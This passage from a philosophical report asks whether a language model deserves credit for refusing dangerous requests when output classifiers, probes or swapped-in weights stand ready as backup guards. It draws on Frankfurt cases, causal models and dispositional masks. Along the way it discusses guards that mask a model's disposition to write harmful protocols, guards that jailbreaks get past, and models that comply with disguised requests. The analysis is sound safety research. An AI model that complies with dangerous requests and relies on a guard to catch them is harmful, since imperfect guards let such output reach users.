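Each of the published results mentioned earlier supplies only part of this experiment. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the production guards off, but the results cover only harmful requests. SecureBio tried both harmful and harmless biology requests on GPT-6 Astra, but with the guards on. The experiment needs matched pairs of requests put to a model with no guard. People who suspect that the guard *masks* a dangerous disposition, keeping it from showing, should want this experiment too.

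Even a good result can mislead. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise other people's pain as a reason not to slap them, and he can act on it, but he inexplicably cannot see that *your* pain counts. His mechanism seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, which don't require perfect receptivity. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for slapping you when he couldn't recognise the reason against it. If Fischer and Ravizza say that Tony's pattern of recognition is too strange to pass, he escapes responsibility for slapping everyone else too, which is also wrong.

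Language models could easily have blind spots of this kind. A model might recognise danger in every field except one, or in every language except one, and still have an excellent average over thousands of varied prompts. Todd and Tognazzini consider several repairs. One is to insist that an agent who can recognise one reason can recognise any reason of the same type, but then Tony could be blind to a whole type. A more promising repair is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present in the case. Most test variations should therefore stay close to the original request, with the same subject, language and disguise, because a model's good answers about explosives are little evidence of why it refused a question about viruses.

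In his doctoral thesis *Actual Control*, Heering (2020) raises a deeper objection to tests of this sort. On the dominant view, an action responds to a reason if the two go together reliably across a range of possible situations. Heering thinks it depends instead on how the reason explains the action in the actual case. A single explanation must cover both why the reason was there and why the agent acted. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request because the prompt contains "virus". The request was dangerous because the user wanted a pathogen, so the danger and the refusal have separate explanations, and it is luck that they occurred together.

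If Heering is right, a model's responses to varied prompts are only evidence about why it refused, and don't settle the question by definition. Engineers can easily accept this, since a model is much less likely to have refused by luck if it keeps refusing when a dangerous request is reworded, and helps when the danger is removed but the wording is kept.

### Cause without dependence

The experiment is about the refusal, not about whether harmful text reached the user. An idle guard seems to cast more doubt on the model's credit for the safe outcome than on its credit for the refusal, because the user would have received nothing harmful even if the model had not refused. How, then, can the refusal have caused that outcome?

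Philosophers call this problem *preemption* and often study it with *structural equations*. Each variable in these equations is 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. To work out what would have happened if an event had gone differently, we change the value of its variable and recalculate the variables that depend on it.

Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, gives a simple example. Assassin poisons Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and dies. If Assassin hadn't poisoned it, Backup would have. The variables A, B and D are 1 if Assassin poisons the coffee, Backup poisons it and Victim dies, respectively, and 0 if not. The equations are A = 1, B = ¬A (not A) and D = A ∨ B (A or B). Setting A to 0 makes B equal to 1, so D is still 1. Victim's death doesn't depend on whether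 Assassin poisoned the coffee, but we have no doubt that Assassin killed Victim. In the common pattern for such cases, described in *Causation As Influence* (2000), one causal chain runs all the way to the effect, while something cuts the rival chain short.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, applies the method to a Frankfurt case. Jones poisons Smith, who dies. If Jones hadn't, Black would have handed him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. The equations are

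SD = JP ∨ JS

JS = BM

BM = ¬JP

where SD means that Smith dies, JP that Jones poisons him, JS that Jones shoots him, and BM that Black manipulates Jones. Smith would have died whatever Jones did about the poison. But Jones's poisoning him is still a cause of his death, by preemption, and Beckers finds the causal structure "entirely unproblematic".

The idle guard has an even simpler model. Let M mean that the main model refuses, G that the guard blocks the answer, and N that no harmful output appears. Then

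G = ¬M

N = M ∨ G

In the actual case M = 1, so G = 0 and N = 1. If we set M to 0, G becomes 1 and N is still 1. So N does not depend on M.

M is nonetheless a cause of N. Beckers starts from the idea that a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. This means that the cause belongs to a group of actual conditions that together guarantee the effect, and that the rest of the group would not guarantee the effect without it. Here M = 1 guarantees N = 1 by itself, whatever the guard does. M = 1 qualifies as a cause because removing it from the group leaves nothing to guarantee N = 1.

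His preferred definition also requires an alternative to the supposed cause that would not have produced the effect along the same path or any part of it. If the model had complied, the output would still have been safe, but the influence would have run from M through G to N, rather than straight from M to N as it actually did. The condition is met, so M = 1 remains a cause. The guard's inaction, G = 0, is not a cause on this definition, because M = 1 was enough without it.

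We can reach the same result by holding the guard's inaction fixed. If G stays at 0 and the model complies, harmful output appears. Collins's *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption* discusses this idea, which is due to Stephen Yablo, as "de facto dependence", meaning that the effect depends on the cause once we hold fixed the fact that the backup does nothing. We have to imagine this for a thrown rock or a poisoned cup, but engineers can do it by putting a guard in shadow mode.

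However, we need some restriction on which facts we may hold fixed. In one of Collins's examples, Billy plants a bomb under Suzy's desk, and she notices it and takes cover. If we hold fixed that there was an explosion, then without Billy's bomb to notice, Suzy would not have taken cover and would have been hurt. Planting the bomb would therefore count as a cause of her survival, which is absurd.

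The equations alone are not enough either. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes a case with exactly the structure of the idle guard. One bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink. Another waits until the antidote is there and then adds poison, which he would not have done otherwise. The drinker survives. If M means that the antidote goes in and G means that the poison stays out, the equations are the same as before. But it would be strange to say that the antidote saved the drinker's life, because there would have been no poison without it.

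I think the cases differ in where the danger comes from. The poison is present only because of the antidote, whereas the user's request is dangerous before the model responds. So it is reasonable to treat the refusal like Assassin's poisoning rather than like the antidote. But this judgement comes from the story and can't be derived from the equations.

### What the model expected

Causing an outcome isn't enough for responsibility. A train driver who hits a car that crosses the track illegally helps to cause a death without being responsible for it. Beckers therefore adds an *epistemic condition*, which concerns what the agent believed before acting. Applied to a refusal, it requires that at least one of these hold, by the model's own probabilities:

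1. Pr(N | refuse) > Pr(N | comply)
2. Pr(N | refuse) = Pr(N | comply), and Pr(refusing causes N) > Pr(complying causes N)

A model that knows of no guard meets condition 1, since refusing makes a safe outcome more likely. If the model is instead certain that a perfect guard checks its output, the probability of a safe outcome is 1 whether it refuses or complies, so condition 1 fails. Condition 2 still holds, since refusing would certainly cause N and complying would not. If the model complied and was blocked, that would not count as causing N on Beckers's definition, because refusing would have produced N by a more direct path contained in the longer one. The model is therefore responsible for the safe outcome even when it is sure that the outcome would have occurred anyway.

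Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. In this case it comes to

d = [Pr(N | refuse) − Pr(N | comply)] + α · [Pr(refusing causes N) − Pr(complying causes N)]

where α is the weight given to causing the outcome as opposed to making it more likely. Suppose that a harmful answer would certainly reach the user if there were no guard. Without a guard, d = 1 + α. If the model expects a guard to catch 95% of harmful answers, d = 0.05 + α. With a perfect guard, only α is left. So a guard that never fires can lower the model's degree of responsibility for the safe outcome, just by being something the model counts on. This doesn't contradict Fischer, because he limited his principle to whether an agent is responsible at all.

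Beckers's definition of responsibility requires little of the agent. He assumes that an AI system has control over any action that results from the correct operation of its program, and he treats responsibility as weaker than praise or blame. His equations have M = 1 whether the model refused because it weighed the harm or because it reacted to a word. The causal model can show that the refusal produced the safe outcome, but finding out what produced the refusal requires something like the experiment with varied requests.

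### Sharks and gunmen

Refusing mostly means not doing something, and omissions are a problem for Fischer's view. In one of his cases, John sees a child struggling in the sea. He believes he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered and walks on. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John is responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

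Fischer has another case that is closer to a guarded refusal. A thug sees an elderly man with a fat wallet stranded beside a Mercedes with a flat tyre. The thug is tempted to rob him but decides against it. He doesn't know that the Mafia has hidden drugs in the car and that five gunmen nearby have orders to shoot anyone who threatens the driver. Fischer concludes that the thug may be responsible for deciding not to rob the man, and for not trying, but not for the fact that he didn't rob him.

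But other omissions seem to support the opposite conclusion. In a case from Randolph Clarke, Sam promises to babysit little Freddy and forgets. A mad scientist was monitoring Sam's thoughts and would have stopped him from remembering, but Sam forgot without any intervention. Sam could not have remembered, and so could not have turned up, yet he seems responsible for not turning up.

Fischer explains the difference by splitting such omissions into two stages. The agent's bodily behaviour must come from a reasons-responsive mechanism, and the result in the world must be sensitive to that behaviour. Sam passes at both stages because the scientist would only have interfered with his memory, and if Sam had gone to Freddy's house, someone would have looked after Freddy. John and the thug fail at the second stage because the sharks and the gunmen would have stopped them from changing the result.

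Most guards are more like the gunmen than the scientist, because they leave the main model free to write a harmful answer and then keep it from reaching the user. If we follow Fischer's verdicts, the model gets credit for refusing and for not starting on the protocol, but not for the fact that the user doesn't get one.

I am not sure that Fischer's own theory supports this. When he tests whether a result is sensitive to what someone did, he sets aside all "triggering events" that didn't actually occur, meaning events that would have started a separate causal chain to the same result. He needs this clause so that idle interveners don't cancel responsibility for consequences. But the gunmen's opening fire looks like one of these events. If we set it aside, the thug would have robbed the man, so he did have guidance control of not robbing him. Fischer admits that the notion is imprecise in borderline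 cases, and a guard is one of them. Its classifier runs the whole time, like sharks patrolling a bay, but the block never happens. The model keeps credit for the safe outcome if we count the block as a triggering event that didn't occur, but loses it if we count the guard as part of the standing conditions.

### The fielder and the wall

The same uncertainty turns up in a puzzle about prevention that has nothing to do with responsibility. In an example from Michael McDermott, a fielder catches a ball that would otherwise have hit a solid wall with a window behind it. *Causes and Explanations*, a paper on structural causal models, quotes David Lewis on whether the catch prevented the window from breaking: "We are ambivalent." The fielder seems to deserve the credit because the ball never reached the wall, but the wall would have protected the window if the fielder had missed.

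*Causes and Explanations* traces the ambivalence to the choice of model. The catch is a cause of the window's safety if we treat the wall's absence as a possibility worth considering, but not if we take the wall for granted. John Collins replaced the wall with a second fielder who would have caught the ball if the first had missed. Most people find it easier to credit the first fielder in this version, probably because a second fielder might have failed to stop the ball and a brick wall couldn't have. *Causes and Explanations* reaches a similar conclusion about two fighter pilots escorting a bomber. Billy shoots down an attacker that Hillary would otherwise have shot down, and his shot still counts as a cause of the mission's success because Hillary might have failed.

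The backup gets no credit for what actually happened under either version. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) includes an everyday example in which a worker deals with the danger in a warehouse before the sprinklers come on. The sprinklers never activated, so they are not what prevented the damage. Whether they would have worked in time is a separate question. A company would be wrong in the same way if it credited its guard with every harmless answer, including those where the guard never intervened.

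How much credit the model deserves for the outcome then depends on how reliably the guard would block a dangerous response. The jailbreak tests showed that real guards are still not fully reliable. Where a guard may well fail, the model's refusal meaningfully lowers the user's chances of getting something dangerous. That effect shrinks as guards improve, but the refusal itself is unaffected because the guard acts only after the model has produced it.

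Some philosophers would deny the model any credit for the outcome if the guard were perfect. Fischer (1998), in *Reply to van Inwagen*, discusses Peter van Inwagen's rule that people are responsible for a fact only if they could at some point have prevented it. With a perfect guard, the model could not have got harmful text to the user. Fischer rejects the rule, which implies that someone with no alternatives is responsible for no facts at all. But even van Inwagen's rule still allows the model credit for refusing if it could have written the harmful answer.

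### How much of an alternative is a blocked draft?

That proviso brings back the "flicker of freedom", the thin alternative that Jones keeps because he could have given the sign that Black was waiting for. *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence* (Fischer, 2012) considers a version of this objection posed as a dilemma. If nothing before Jones's choice fully determines it, then whatever sign he has given, he can still *begin* to choose otherwise at the last moment, even if Black cuts him off. If earlier events do determine his choice, Frankfurt's defenders can't just declare Jones responsible, because their opponents doubt that anyone is responsible when earlier events determine everything.

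Fischer assumes determinism in his example. Jones raises his left eyebrow before choosing the Democrat and his right before choosing the Republican. Black sees the left eyebrow go up and does not intervene. Fischer takes no position on whether determinism by itself removes Jones's alternatives. He argues that determinism and Black's presence together remove them, and that neither helps explain why Jones voted for Obama. He concludes that Jones's inability to do otherwise is irrelevant to whether he is responsible.

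If some alternative survives, Fischer thinks it is too slight to matter. He compares it to a pilgrim's option to leave at 7:05 instead of 7:00, which has nothing to do with what makes the pilgrimage worthwhile.

This reply doesn't work for a guard that reads finished answers, because a complete harmful answer is more than a flicker of freedom. Such a guard is therefore a poor counterexample to the principle of alternative possibilities. But this doesn't weaken the view that the refusal is the model's own. The model could have written the protocol, so even people who think responsibility requires alternatives have no reason here to reject that view.

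Joseph de la Torre Dwyer, in *A Fundamental Failure of Frankfurt's Agentic Counterfactual Intervention*, argues that the classic stories treat Black as an agent while giving him no real agency, and that Jones's alternatives return once Black's agency is restored. The objection seems less worrying for a classifier, which nobody needs to regard as an agent.

Probes make the flicker objection harder to dismiss. If a probe could stop the model before it wrote a word, the model's only alternative would be a pattern of activations, which is not much more than a raised eyebrow. Anyone who still called the refusal the model's own would need Fischer's argument that it doesn't matter whether the model could have done otherwise.

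## The view that the guard hides a disposition the model still has

Some philosophers think Fischer was wrong to grant that Jones had no alternative. They argue that Jones kept his ability to act differently, and that Black only stood ready to stop him from using it. They build on work about *dispositions*, tendencies such as fragility that a thing can have without ever showing them. The idea is less comforting when applied to guards, because a guard might hide a model's tendency to give dangerous help without changing it.

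### Fragile things that wouldn't break

Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, rejects the *simple conditional analysis* of dispositions and credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. According to this analysis, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s, so a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

*Dispositions* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Martin's counterexample, a device called the electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The electro-fink detects that a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would therefore conduct if touched, even though it is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire dead at the moment of contact, much as a fast circuit breaker does.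 A *fink* is anything that adds or removes a disposition at the moment a test would reveal it.

In Lewis's own example, a sorcerer is fond of a fragile glass. He only watches it, but if anything struck it, he would cast a spell to toughen it before it could break. Lewis thinks the glass is still fragile, because it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line, and they are fragile. He holds that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions.

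A *mask* leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. Foam packing masks a glass's fragility, and an antidote masks a poison's tendency to kill. A *mimic* makes a thing behave as if it had a disposition it lacks. Lewis imagines a man who hates the sound a styrofoam dish makes when struck. When he hears it, he tears the dish apart, so the dish would end up broken if struck even though it isn't fragile.

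Lewis repairs the analysis roughly as follows:

x is disposed at time t to give r to s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t such that, if x underwent s at t and kept B for long enough, s and B together would cause x to give r.

An *intrinsic* property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. For the glass, B is its molecular structure. The repair handles the sorcerer, whose spell removes B, but not the packed glass, which keeps B and still doesn't break. For masks such as packing, Lewis prefers to describe the stimulus more exactly, as in saying that a poison kills if someone swallows it *without its antidote*.

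### How Jones keeps his ability

Smith starts *Rational Capacities* from the difference between failing to use a capacity and not having it. We hold people responsible in the first case but not in the second. Cohen and Handfield (2007) explain in *Finking Frankfurt* that Smith has two capacities in mind, the capacity to form correct beliefs about what is worth doing and the capacity to act on them. Smith says that to find out whether people have these capacities, we should ignore everything outside the relevant features of their brains, so long as it isn't actually interfering. Black is outside Jones's brain and isn't interfering, so Jones keeps his capacity to do otherwise, just as the glass stays fragile while the sorcerer watches.

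In Michael Fara's simpler version, quoted in Whittle's *Dispositional Abilities* (2010), people are able to do something in given circumstances if and only if they are disposed, in those circumstances, to do it when they try. On this view, Jones has that disposition and Black would only mask it.

Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes two kinds of ability, according to Franklin's review of her 2013 book *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*. A person has the *narrow ability* to do something if they are physically and mentally capable of it. A *wide ability* also requires the opportunity and no external obstacles. A skilled cyclist with no bicycle for hundreds of miles has only the narrow ability to ride. Vihvelin thinks Jones keeps both kinds of ability to do otherwise, and she classifies interveners by what triggers them. A *Bodyguard* intervenes when the agent begins to do the wrong thing, so the agent can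 at least begin. A *Preemptor* responds to some earlier sign. An output classifier is a Bodyguard, while a probe that triggers before the model produces its first word is closer to a Preemptor.

A Preemptor seems to leave Jones no opportunity. Vihvelin answers that an obstacle is something that would make an attempt fail, and a Preemptor never lets an attempt begin. Franklin finds this hard to accept, because something that stops people from trying looks like an excellent example of an obstacle.

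Yishai Cohen's *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases* attacks the same point with a story about Julie, who stands across a chasm from an injured camper. She knows that Black would make a bridge appear if a sign in her brain showed she was about to step off the cliff. She walks away to catch a concert, and Black does nothing. Julie was able to help, but only because of what Black would have done. Cohen argues that if an intervener who does nothing can give someone a wide ability, another can take one away, and that this happens to Jones.

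Whittle grants that Jones keeps a *global* ability to do otherwise, in that he succeeds in a good range of circumstances, but she doubts that this is the ability that matters. She gives the example of Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns. Ben still has the global ability to swim, but that is no reason to blame him for not saving the child. We care about his *local* ability, the ability to swim while tied to a chair. She also imagines that Black leaves his device in Jones's head permanently, programmed with every decision Jones is to make, and that through a series of coincidences it never has to act. Jones then lacks even the global ability, yet he still seems responsible for what he does.

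These objections are a serious problem for anyone who wants to defend the principle of alternative possibilities. They are less of a problem for the suspicion about guards, which doesn't depend on what responsibility requires, only on the point that a guard can be ready to intervene without changing the model itself.

But the argument about Jones doesn't carry over directly to a model, because Fara's disposition is to do otherwise *if one tries*, whereas the worry about a model is what it would do *if someone asked*. A good locksmith is disposed to open your front door if she tries, but not if a burglar asks her to. Similarly, a model may be able to write a virus protocol without being at all inclined to write one on request. Showing that an idle guard leaves the ability in place therefore doesn't show that the model has an inclination for the guard to hide.

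### Which guards mask and which guards fink

An output classifier masks the main model's disposition. If the model starts to write a laboratory protocol, the classifier stops the output but does not change the model's weights. The model therefore keeps what Lewis calls B, the intrinsic property that underlies the disposition, and it may well start the same protocol again if the user repeats the request.

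A mask doesn't need to have done anything yet. In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn points out that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. An idle guard can therefore be a mask, provided the model has a disposition to mask. Turyn also warns against confusing masks with chance. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request for a protocol nineteen times and comply on the twentieth. The guard explains why no protocol appeared the twentieth time, but not the other nineteen, when the model didn't write one.

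An input classifier that blocks a request, by contrast, keeps it from reaching the model. This protects the user from a dangerous answer but leaves the model's own reaction untested, just as catching a falling glass doesn't show whether it would have broken.

A fink has to change the model itself. A system could do this by detecting a dangerous request, swapping in altered weights that make the model refuse, and restoring the originals afterwards. The original model might have complied, but users who make dangerous requests get the altered one. The swap could also come after the first few words of the response. Lewis notes that some dispositions take time to produce their effect, so a fink can succeed by removing one partway through. The hidden safeguard that Anthropic withdrew from Fable 5 in June 2026 may be a real example. OpenAI's stricter refusal boundary for high-risk accounts is not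 quite one, because the trigger is the account's history rather than the request.

This distinction affects what developers can inspect. If the system keeps the drafts that an output classifier blocks, developers can read them to see what the main model was about to output. A fink that acts early enough prevents the model from producing a harmful draft, so developers have none to read.

When Fable 5's classifier fires and Opus answers instead, the model being tested has changed. Lewis describes a similar case, in which a glass would lose its molecular structure on impact and instantly gain another, equally brittle one. The glass would break, but its breaking would not show the fragility it had before. Likewise, the guarded system is still disposed to answer harmless questions about viruses, but on a different basis, so its answer is evidence about Opus rather than Fable.

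Finally, a guard can mask one disposition and mimic another at the same time. If it deletes a protocol and the product shows "I can't help with that", the guard masks the model's disposition to provide the protocol, and the user sees what a model that refuses by itself would have produced. *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn, 2026) shows that this combination is possible. In its example, a gust of wind knocks a golfer's putt off line and a jet from a sprinkler knocks it back, so the ball goes in, but not because of the golfer's skill.

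### Two models behind the same guard

Suppose a company has two models, A and B, and puts the same perfect output classifier behind each. A user asks for a short story about growing a virus. Model A refuses, while Model B writes the protocol and the classifier deletes it. The user sees the same message in both cases, and this is true for every dangerous request.

| Claim | With model A | With model B |
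|---|---|---|
| The main model is disposed to refuse | True | False |
| The main model is disposed to write the protocol | False | True, but the guard masks it |
| The guarded system is disposed to deliver the protocol | False | False |
| The guarded system would deliver the protocol if the guard failed | False | True |
| The guarded system behaves like a model that refuses by itself | True, because it contains one | True, by mimicry |

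The two columns match on what the guarded system does but differ on the model inside it. Whittle discusses a similar case from Alexander Bird, in which a fail-safe mechanism monitors a pile of uranium and lowers boron rods into it if the radiation reaches a critical point. The pile is disposed to undergo a chain reaction even though the pile together with the lowered rods is not, since the two are different things.

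Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother will deal with anyone who bothers him. We might say it is dangerous to mess with Willie, but the disposition that protects him belongs to his brother. Model B is in Willie's position because the guard makes the product safe to offer.

We can still call the product with model B safe, because it doesn't matter which component keeps the protocol from the user. "Safe product" works like "lethal virus", another of Lewis's examples. We call HIV a lethal virus although it mostly kills by weakening the body's defences against other infections. "A model that refuses" works like "fragile", because the refusal has to come from the model. Lewis thinks "fragile" implies breaking by a certain direct process, which is why it sounds odd to call the styrofoam dish fragile.

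Perfect guards don't exist, and Turyn argues that masks come in degrees. Thin bubble wrap still masks a glass's fragility, though less well than thick wrap, and a masked glass sometimes breaks anyway. Suppose that model A writes the protocol 2% of the time, model B writes it 90% of the time, and the guard misses one protocol in a hundred. The chance that a user gets the protocol is the product of the two rates:

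with A: 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

with B: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009

Both systems look very safe in a short test, but the one with model B leaks 45 times as often. The numbers are invented, and a real guard might miss one model's answers more often than the other's.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights behind different guards, so Anthropic has in effect built Lewis's production line. Lewis's principle that duplicates have the same dispositions implies that Fable's main model is as disposed to write software exploits as Mythos's is, provided both receive the same instructions with the request.

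Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who defend the simple analysis, say instead that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. They would presumably say that Fable is disposed to write exploits only without its guard. Lewis suspects that such disagreements may be a matter of book-keeping. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, reconciles the two descriptions with the example of a factory worker who wraps vases in foam. The worker thinks the vases are disposed to break, while a vandal who tries to smash them through the foam thinks they aren't. Both are right, because they have different circumstances in mind. A claim that a model "tends to refuse" therefore means little unless we know whether the guard was on.

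### The willing addict

Cohen and Handfield accept Smith's reply for ordinary Frankfurt cases. In their version, Claudius puts a device in Laertes' brain that will make him stab Hamlet if he wavers, but Laertes stabs Hamlet of his own accord. They count Claudius and the device as external to Laertes, even though the device is in his head. A duplicate of Laertes without Claudius or the device could hold back, so the real Laertes has that ability too.

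Cohen and Handfield think the reply fails when the standby mechanism belongs to the agent. Their first example is a glass made of a substance that toughens as soon as something strikes it. They think this glass isn't fragile, rather than fragile with a built-in fink. They use Choi's test of whether any exact duplicate of the thing, under the same laws of nature, would obviously have the disposition. The sorcerer's glass has duplicates that are plainly fragile, but every duplicate of the self-toughening glass also toughens when struck and would break only if something outside it interfered. Cohen and Handfield therefore propose that nothing inside an object can fink or mask its dispositions. When an object acquires a property that would do so, it loses the disposition.

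Frankfurt's *willing addict* has a mechanism of this kind. Her craving for a drug would force her to take it if she went without it for long. She never goes that long without it, because she chooses to take it regularly, and she may not know that she is addicted. She seems as responsible for taking the drug as Laertes is for the stabbing. Smith has to say that she is able to abstain, and that her addiction only finks or masks that ability.

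If the addiction is part of her, this can't be right, because a duplicate of her would be addicted too. So she has no disposition to abstain, and either the principle of alternative possibilities is false or she isn't responsible. Smith could say she isn't responsible, but we seem to judge her as we judge Laertes, and it would be odd to keep one judgement and drop the other. He could also say that she is responsible only because she once chose to become addicted. Cohen and Handfield reply that we don't ask what she foresaw at the time, and that she would seem just as responsible if she had been born addicted.

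Smith could say that the addiction isn't really part of her, but he would need a reason to exclude it, since anyone with exactly her psychology would have it. Defining her true self as the parts that aren't addicted assumes what he has to prove. It also implies that if the willing addict can abstain, so can the *unwilling* addict, who hates the addiction and always loses the struggle against it. But we excuse the unwilling addict because abstaining seems impossible.

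Smith might answer that the unwilling addict has the ability but deserves to be excused because failing to use it doesn't explain the behaviour. Cohen and Handfield suspect that this makes sense only if the addiction prevents the addict from using the ability, in which case the willing addict deserves the same excuse. They conclude that the ability required by the principle of alternative possibilities can't be a disposition, but they don't claim to have refuted the principle. In *'Brain-Malfunction' Cases and the Dispositionalist Reply to Frankfurt's Attack on PAP*, Janzen (2016) argues that cases involving a malfunctioning brain also escape the dispositional reply.

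A language model could be built like the willing addict. Suppose it refuses to write the protocol because it registers the danger, but its training has also left it with a reflex that would have produced a refusal if the first process had failed. According to Cohen and Handfield, this model has no disposition to comply. Its refusal still came from registering the danger, which is what matters if we judge agents by the mechanism that actually operated. Knowing that a model couldn't have done anything but refuse is not enough to explain why it refused.

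### Can a thing mask its own disposition?

Randolph Clarke thinks it can. Kittle reports Clarke's example of a strong man who acquires a condition that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke would say the man is strong until he touches it. Clarke also remembers breaking free of the defenders in a childhood game of American football, running for the goal and dropping the ball. He thinks he was able to score but that his own tendency to drop the ball masked that ability.

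Choi objects that Clarke's reasoning about the football leads to absurd results. Choi argues that we would also have to say that aluminium is disposed to rust, because it has the kind of structure that makes metals rust, even though a skin of oxide forms and protects it. We would have to say that healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky, because they are heavy enough to, even though they can fly. In the football case, Turyn reports Choi's view that the runner has only a *probabilistic* disposition to score, which sometimes fails. Turyn agrees about that case but thinks drunkenness is a better one, since it is an internal state that interferes with what the drinker can do. Lewis also allowed built-in finks. He thought a single glass could be disposed both to break and not to break, with a different internal basis for each.

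Kittle suggests that whether something can have two opposing dispositions depends on the circumstances in which each is supposed to show and on how often it has to show. A bird in ordinary air flies nearly every time it tries, so it can't also be disposed to fall in those circumstances, though it is still disposed to fall in a vacuum. Scoring is hard, so a boy might count as disposed to score if he succeeds on 30% of his runs, and as disposed to drop the ball if he drops it on 20%. He can have both dispositions in the same game, and one can mask the other.

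This matters for refusal that developers have trained into a model's weights. Suppose they start with a helpful-only model, which complies with dangerous requests, and train it until it refuses them. The training has either removed the model's disposition to comply or left it in place and added something to the model that masks it.

On the views of Choi and of Cohen and Handfield, training removes the disposition. Glassblowers similarly anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, and the joint doesn't keep its earlier fragility underneath. The claim that the helpful-only model is the real one and is still there underneath runs into Smith's problem with the addict again. The trained refusal is in the same weights as everything else the model does, so we would need a reason to exclude it from the real model. The fact that further training could bring the compliance back isn't enough to show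 that the disposition remains. Whittle observes that iron breaks easily at extremely low temperatures, and we don't call it fragile for that reason.

Clarke's view allows the disposition to survive, and Kittle's test indicates where to look for it. Fable 5.1 rarely gave harmful help when Anthropic tested it with the production guards off, so it is unlikely to have a strong disposition to comply in those circumstances. But disguised requests are different circumstances, and the older model in Anthropic's 2025 test refused few of the jailbreak prompts by itself. A model can be strongly disposed both to refuse plain requests and to comply with disguised ones, just as a bird is disposed to fly in air and to fall in a vacuum. If so, training has changed how the model responds to some requests and left its other responses as they were, without masking any disposition.

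The suspicious view is therefore better supported for guards than for training. An external guard can hide a model's tendency to comply because the guard is not part of the model. If developers instead trained the model to do the guard's job, the protection would become part of the model's own dispositions, at least on Choi's view. So it matters what counts as part of the model. The boundary is clear enough for a filter that reads finished text, but much less clear for a probe that reads the model's activations.

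## The view that the whole guarded system is the agent

This report has so far treated the guard as part of the main model's surroundings, like the foam around a packed glass. But ordinary users deal only with the whole product, which either provides the virus protocol or doesn't, and they naturally say that the product refused. If they are literally right, there is little point in asking whether the model or the guard refused, much like asking which half of a person's brain declined an invitation.

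### The swimmer and the surgeon

The case for taking them literally begins with an objection to Frankfurt that Neil Levy published in 2008. *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual* (Cova 2014) explains it with a case in which Connie votes Republican of her own accord, although a neuroscientist who has put a chip in her brain stands ready to make her do so. Frankfurt's followers say that adding a neuroscientist who never intervenes can't change her responsibility for the vote.

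Levy doubts that adding the neuroscientist changes nothing, and he gives a case where a similar addition seems to change a lot. Jillian sees a child drowning. She swims well and thinks she could save the child, but she underestimates her phobia of deep water, which would make her panic and fail. Without her knowledge, a kind neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain. If she decided to save the child, he would use the chip to calm her and she would succeed. She doesn't try, so the surgeon does nothing and the child drowns.

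Levy's argument then runs as follows:

1. Without the surgeon, Jillian could not have saved the child, so she is not responsible for the death (though we can blame her for not trying).
2. With the surgeon standing by, she would have succeeded if she had tried, so she is responsible for the death.
3. The surgeon never acts. So someone who merely stands by can give an agent a capacity on which responsibility depends.
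4. If so, someone who merely stands by may also be able to take such a capacity away.
5. Frankfurt's followers assume that Black and the neuroscientist take nothing of the kind away, and they have given no reason for assuming it.

Levy calls the surgeon a Frankfurt enabler and Black a Frankfurt disabler. He thinks it is unprincipled to count enablers but ignore disablers when we work out what people are capable of. He claims only that we aren't entitled to assume Connie is responsible, not to have shown that she isn't.

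Cohen makes a similar complaint with a new version of the story about Julie and the injured camper. This time the bridge across the chasm is already there, and Black would remove it if he saw the sign that Julie was about to set out. If what Black would have done meant that Julie could help the camper in the original story, it also means that she can't in this one, and Cohen thinks the same is true of Jones. What Black would do depends on the sign, not on what Julie or Jones knows, so it doesn't matter that Julie knows about Black and Jones, in Frankfurt's story, doesn't. Unlike Levy, Cohen accepts that Jones is responsible and denies only that he could have done otherwise.

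When we describe what a product can do, we readily count components that act only when needed. Suppose a coding assistant contains a model that sometimes leaves out a bracket and a checking program that puts it back. We would say that the assistant can write working code, even after a session in which the model made no mistakes and the checker had nothing to repair. If the idle checker counts when we describe the assistant, an idle guard should count when we describe a chatbot. It would then be odd to insist that the guarded chatbot can give out a virus protocol because the model inside it could write one.

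This goes further than Levy, who was writing about what Jillian can do, not about a combined agent of Jillian and her surgeon. But if her capacity to save the child depends partly on the surgeon, it is only a small further claim that the capacity belongs to the two of them together.

### What the surgeon adds

Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna deny that the surgeon gives Jillian any new capacity. They hold that an agent gains or loses a capacity only when someone actually intervenes. Jillian would therefore have become able to save the child if she had tried, but she never became able. Levy answers that capacities are dispositions, and that inactive parts of the environment can help make up a disposition.

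Randolph Clarke objects that Jillian is responsible for an omission, whereas Connie did something. Cova develops the similar thought that what someone has omitted to do depends on what they could have done. Jillian omits to try to save the child whether or not the surgeon is there, but she omits to save the child only if he is. Perhaps he gives her only a new possibility and not a new ability, as if she were carrying a potion that would switch off her phobia for a while. Connie's vote, by contrast, is a vote for the Republican whether or not anyone is standing by to intervene.

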